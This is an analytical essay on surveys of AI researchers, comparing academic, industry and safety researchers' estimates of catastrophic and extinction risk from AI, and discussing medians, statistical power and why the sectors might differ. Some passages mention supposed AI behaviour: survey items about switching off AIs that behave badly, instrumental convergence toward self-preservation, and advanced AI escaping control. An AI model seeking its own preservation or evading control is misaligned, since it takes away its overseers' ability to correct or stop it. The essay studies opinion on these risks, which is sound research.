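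The wording of the question matters at least as much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both (77 + 43 − 100). Someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to work on it, but a survey that asked only one of the two questions could make the same people look alarmed or dismissive.

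Surveys also differ in the kind of AI they cover. In ESPAI, HLMI means machines that outperform human workers at every task. Most respondents to the 2019 survey considered machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Field's respondents considered AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A sector difference that appears in one survey but not another could therefore come from the questions.

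### ESPAI's nearly equal medians

ESPAI provides the largest comparison. These are the median probabilities that each sector gave to the five long-run outcomes of HLMI in 2023:

| Outcome of HLMI | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 12.75% |
| On balance good | 25% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% |

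The columns do not add up to 100% because the median answer for each outcome can come from a different person. Industry researchers gave the two bad outcomes the same probabilities as academics did. They gave slightly higher probabilities to the two good outcomes, so they may have been more optimistic about how much good AI might do.

Even the difference in optimism may be smaller than it looks. The industry median of 12.75% is almost certainly the average of the two middle answers, since hardly anyone would type that number. Most people choose round numbers such as 10% or 15%, and a few more or fewer optimists could have moved the median to either one.

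Grace and colleagues also compared the sectors' answers to ESPAI's direct questions about extinction or similar disempowerment, and again both medians were 5%. They don't say which of the three versions of the question they used. It almost certainly wasn't the one about losing control of AI, because 51% of the people who answered that version gave at least a 10% chance, so at least one sector's median would have been above 5%.

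### How equal medians can hide a difference

Because so many people answer exactly 5%, two groups with that median can still disagree strongly. Here are two imaginary groups of 100:

| Probability of extinction | Academics who give it | Industry researchers who give it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 40 |
| 5% | 35 | 15 |
| 10% | 25 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 45 |

The median estimate of the chance of extinction is 5% among both academic and industry researchers. But the average is about 5% for academics and 15% for industry researchers, and 25% of academics put the chance at 10% or more, compared with 45% of industry researchers. For policy, the share of researchers who consider extinction fairly likely may matter more than the median.

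In ESPAI, for example, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, while the average fell from 14% to 9%. Anyone who looked only at the medians would have concluded that opinion had not changed.

Two groups' medians can also match on one question and differ on another. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 5% both for people who had studied in Asia and for people who had studied in North America. When ESPAI asked directly about extinction, the median was 10% for the Asia group and 5% for the North America group. The academic and industry medians matched on both questions, which makes a large difference between those groups less likely but doesn't rule one out.

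Among all respondents, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The published figures limit how much more common this answer could be among industry researchers than among academics. The median industry answer was 5%, so fewer than half of industry researchers can have given 10% or more. If a fifth of respondents work in industry and the rest in academia, at least 35% of academics must have given 10% or more for the total to reach 38%. The industry share could therefore be at most 15 points higher than the academic share. The medians allow a much larger gap in the other direction, such as 0% of industry researchers and 47.5% of academics.

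Averaging the outcomes into a single score would be worse than comparing medians. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports the forecasts from the 2019 survey, summarised respondents' outlook this way. A neutral outcome counts as 0 and an "on balance good" one as 1, so an extremely bad outcome presumably counts as −2. The average was 0.59. Human extinction would then count as only twice as bad as a mildly disappointing result. If researchers in one sector moved 5 percentage points of probability from neutral to extremely bad and 5 more from neutral to extremely good, that sector's score wouldn't change.

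Comparing the whole distributions would be better. Grace and colleagues have released ESPAI's anonymised answers, so anyone could do this if the file records each person's sector. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would compare the share of each sector that answered at or below each probability from 0% to 100%, and find the largest gap between the two shares. With 400 people from industry and 1,600 from academia, that gap would have to be at least about 8 percentage points to be statistically significant.

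### How large a gap could surveys miss?

For a simple percentage, the smallest gap that a survey is likely to detect is approximately

Smallest gap = 2.8 × √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the overall percentage, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% threshold of statistical significance, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of reaching it. For a view held by 38% of people, the results are:

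| Comparison | Group sizes | Smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI's question about HLMI, if a fifth of 2,000 people are in industry | 400 and 1,600 | 8 points |
| An ESPAI extinction question with 650 answers, if a fifth are from industry | 130 and 520 | 13 points |
| Two small groups | 40 and 40 | 30 points |
| Field's industry and academic respondents | about 14 and 55 | 41 points |

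The size of the smaller group largely determines how small a gap a survey can detect. With 400 people in industry, even an unlimited number of academics would lower the smallest detectable gap only from 7.6 to 6.8 points. Survey teams comparing the sectors should therefore put most of their effort into recruiting more people from industry.

A result of "no significant difference" is also easier to interpret with a margin of error. If exactly 38% of each ESPAI group gave at least a 10% chance, the 95% interval for the gap would be about 5 points either way, which would be good evidence that the sectors broadly agree. With two groups of 40, the interval would be 21 points either way, so the same result would be little evidence of agreement.

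### Sector results from 2019 and 2024

Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage various issues carefully over the next ten years. They did not ask for the probability of extinction in this part of the survey. The nearest items were "critical AI systems failures", such as a regional power cut lasting several days or a trillion-dollar market crash, and making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. Respondents rated each issue from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important):

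| Issue | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Critical AI failures | 2.57 | 2.53 |
| Safe and aligned AI | 2.36 | 2.38 |
| Jobs lost to automation | 2.27 | 2.24 |
| Cyber attacks | 2.32 | 2.50 |
| Surveillance | 2.47 | 2.67 |
| Data privacy | 2.50 | 2.71 |

Academic and industry researchers gave almost the same answers to the two questions closest to catastrophic risk. Only 51 industry researchers rated each item, but the margins of error still make a gap of more than about a quarter of a point unlikely. The largest difference in the table is for data privacy, which industry researchers considered more important. A gap of that size would occur by chance in under 1% of single comparisons, but in roughly 9% of surveys that compare 13 issues, as this one did.

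Industry and academic researchers also agreed about whether AI safety research should have more priority. Their answers differed by less than 0.01 on a five-point scale after adjusting for gender, region and familiarity with the subject. The survey defined safety broadly, as making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operator intends, so researchers could support it without considering extinction.

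The London survey of preprint authors in 2024 found more differences, though mostly on other subjects. O'Donovan and colleagues compared sectors because they expected researchers at different institutions to have different worries. Asked about their greatest worry, 7% of company researchers mentioned hype, compared with 4% of those in universities and research organisations. Company researchers were also somewhat more likely to mention jobs (9% against 7%), and almost none mentioned the environment (0% against 2%). It is unclear exactly how strong this evidence is, because the paper gives the same p-value, 0.00002, for hype, the environment and an unrelated comparison about privacy.

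The paper does not report views on existential risk by sector, although 23% of the respondents worked in industry or government. A comparison of that size could probably detect a gap of two percentage points, such as 3% versus 5%.

Company researchers were also more likely than academics to agree that the public is too worried about AI's dangers. This is the clearest sign in any of these surveys that industry is more relaxed about risk, but it reflects researchers' views of the public's worry rather than their own estimates of the risk. A researcher may think the public is too afraid of chatbots and still give extinction a 5% chance. Similar shares of academic and company researchers agreed that most people do not understand AI's potential risks.

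### Safety researchers stand apart

In Field's survey, the large gap was between safety researchers and everyone else. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. About 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

Participants chose the description that best fitted their current work. Field's percentages and averages imply that the comparison included about 55 academics, 14 people in industry and seven safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) before reading a short text about AI. These are six of the nine:

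| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
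| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

Across all nine statements, academics differed from industry researchers by an average of 0.23 points and from safety researchers by 0.96. Chance could easily produce any of the gaps between academia and industry. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, a survey of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap were about a full point or more.

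These seven people differ from the academics by 1.7 points on that statement, a gap too large to be a plausible accident of sampling, even though seven people would normally be too few to support any conclusion. It is much less certain that safety researchers in general are this worried, because a fellowship on AI safety attracts people who already take the danger seriously.

The categories also affect the comparison between academia and industry. A member of a company's safety team would probably choose "AI safety researcher" over "industry engineer or researcher", which would leave the industry group without some of its most worried people. If all seven safety researchers worked for companies, adding them to the industry group would lower its average on "overstated" from 3.57 to 2.90, below the academic average of 3.27, making industry the more worried sector. The real effect must be smaller,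 since most of the seven came through the fellowship. Any survey that treats safety as a third sector has this problem.

People's expectations of what AI will become seem to predict their worries better than whether they work at a company. Field found that answers tended to form two clusters. Some people see advanced AI as a tool that its owners can control, and others see it as an agent that might escape control. The first group knew less about AI safety and wanted AGI sooner. A similar divide mattered more than sector in the London survey, where about 5% of researchers who considered AGI inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not.

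### Inside the frontier companies

"Industry" includes a bank's fraud-detection team, a medical software start-up and the people who train the most capable models. The last group could hold very different views without affecting the overall result for industry.

Suppose a survey has 400 industry respondents, 30 of them from frontier companies. Among the other 370, 35% give extinction at least a 10% chance. If 80% of the frontier staff do too, the figure for industry as a whole is 38%. If only 5% of them do, it is 33%. A 75-point difference among frontier staff would therefore change the industry figure by less than 6 points, which is smaller than any gap ESPAI would be likely to detect. Safety teams are a small part of frontier companies, so their views would be even harder to see in the results.

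Individual researchers have taken very different positions in public. In May 2023, many well-known figures in AI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as academics such as Yoshua Bengio. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, put the probability of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts it at 99%.

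Some ordinary staff have also spoken out. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter that listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI. The letter is evidence that some employees were seriously worried, but the signers were a tiny fraction of the two companies' workforce, so we can't tell from it how common their views were among their colleagues.

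The number of signatures on a letter can be a poor guide to how many people agree with it. In 2018, over 3,000 Google employees, a few percent of the workforce, signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, which applied computer vision to US military operations. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed conference authors a year later, 59% supported Google's decision not to renew the contract and 9% opposed it. The two percentages are not directly comparable because conference authors are not Google employees, and many or few of the employees who didn't sign may have agreed with the petition.

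Only a survey of frontier staff could settle how common each view is. It would need about 370 responses from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between two groups around the 38% level. Comparing academics, frontier safety teams, other frontier researchers and the rest of industry would take nearly 1,500 responses in total. If only 10% responded, as in ESPAI's industry group, the survey would have to invite about 3,700 people from each of the three industry groups. Frontier safety teams may not have that many people, so the companies would probably have to encourage everyone on those teams to answer.

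### Four possible explanations

The sectors could differ, or appear not to, for several reasons. Each leads to a different prediction:

| Explanation | What surveys would show |
|---|---|
| People choose jobs that suit their views | Differences appear before people start the job and change little afterwards |
| Employees have a financial interest in AI | Industry researchers report less risk and trust companies more, especially if they own shares |
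| Employees have access to unreleased models | Frontier staff differ from academics and from the rest of industry, mainly on questions about the near future |
| Employers limit what staff can say | Staff sound more worried in anonymous answers, or after they leave, than in public |

Researchers who fear a catastrophe from AI may join a frontier company's safety team to help prevent one, or they may refuse to work there. Joining raises the average level of worry among the company's staff and refusing lowers it, so the two effects can cancel out. This would explain why safety researchers' views differ from those of other researchers while academia and industry as a whole have similar views.

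The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Field found that the people least concerned about catastrophic risk were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. One example is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Learning such ideas may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to study them. In 2019, academic and industry researchers were about equally familiar with AI safety, at 2.2 and 2.3 out of 4, respectively.

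Surveying the same researchers as they change jobs would show whether their views already differed before they joined a company or changed afterward. A later change would probably be due to the job or its incentives, while an earlier difference would probably reflect who chooses to work in industry. Three years after the 2016 ESPAI, Zhang and colleagues recontacted all 352 respondents, apparently the first attempt to repeat an AI forecasting survey with the same people. They could match the forecasts of only 49. Even if ten of those had moved between sectors, the sample would be far too small to distinguish these explanations.

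Evidence from 2019 gives little support to financial interest as an explanation for any difference between the sectors. Respondents rated how far they trusted various organisations to develop AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Industry researchers rated OpenAI 1.21 and academics rated it 1.55. Industry researchers also trusted Google, Apple and Amazon less than academics did, but trusted Microsoft and Facebook slightly more. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of sector on trust across all the organisations. Industry researchers were also more opposed than academics to colleagues building surveillance tools for intelligence agencies.

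Industry and academic researchers in the London survey also gave similar answers to a question in which AI companies have a direct commercial interest. Companies benefit if they can train models on any public text or images without asking, yet 43% of industry researchers thought companies should need the creator's explicit permission, not significantly fewer than the 47% of academics.

Other results fit the financial-interest explanation better. Company researchers were more likely to think that the public worries too much, and ESPAI's industry respondents were slightly more hopeful about very good outcomes. About 36% of Field's industry group wanted rapid development of more powerful AI, although that was probably just five people. Academics are also an imperfect comparison group, because many depend on company grants. The 2019 survey took place before ChatGPT started a boom that made shares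 in some AI companies extremely valuable. Financial interest may therefore influence researchers more now, particularly at frontier companies.

People at AI companies have access to unreleased models, so they can know about a breakthrough months before everyone else. In autumn 2019, conference authors gave AI a 50% chance of matching human performance across a set of Atari games by 2024. In March 2020, five to six months after most of them had answered, DeepMind announced a system that did so. A researcher on that project could probably have given a much better forecast. More recently, Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find weaknesses in cryptography, another important discovery that people inside the companies knew about first.

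It is less clear that such knowledge changes views about catastrophe. Among the 2019 respondents, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between forecasts for specific milestones and for human-level AI, so someone who learns that one milestone is close may not revise their forecast for human-level AI. Seeing a powerful model early could also reassure staff if the model turns out to be easy to control. Access would therefore be a reason to expect frontier staff to have different opinions, but not to expect them to be more or less worried.

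Surveys taken before and after a model's release could help test this explanation. If frontier staff differ from other researchers because they have access to unreleased models, the gap should shrink once outsiders can use those models. A gap that stayed the same for years would need another explanation.

The employees who signed the 2024 letter said confidentiality agreements kept them from raising their concerns publicly. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Hinton said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. These cases are good evidence that some people at AI companies felt unable to speak freely, but they don't show how many did, because people who felt free to speak had no such reason to sign a letter or resign.

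The 2019 survey suggests that researchers may have concerns they don't voice publicly. Zhang and colleagues asked what researchers would do if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. About 51% said they would express concern to a superior, but only 25% said they would speak out publicly under their own name. If the same pattern held for catastrophic risk, about half of those willing to raise concerns internally would not do so publicly. The question was hypothetical, though, and the respondents included academics as well as company staff.

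An anonymous survey should reduce this problem, and ESPAI's organizers promised respondents anonymity. But anonymity is harder to guarantee in a small group. Zhang and colleagues did not release individual answers, partly because they thought readers might identify some respondents. A doctoral student at a large university has little to fear from that. But a safety researcher at a frontier company, with perhaps a few dozen colleagues in similar jobs, might decide not to answer.
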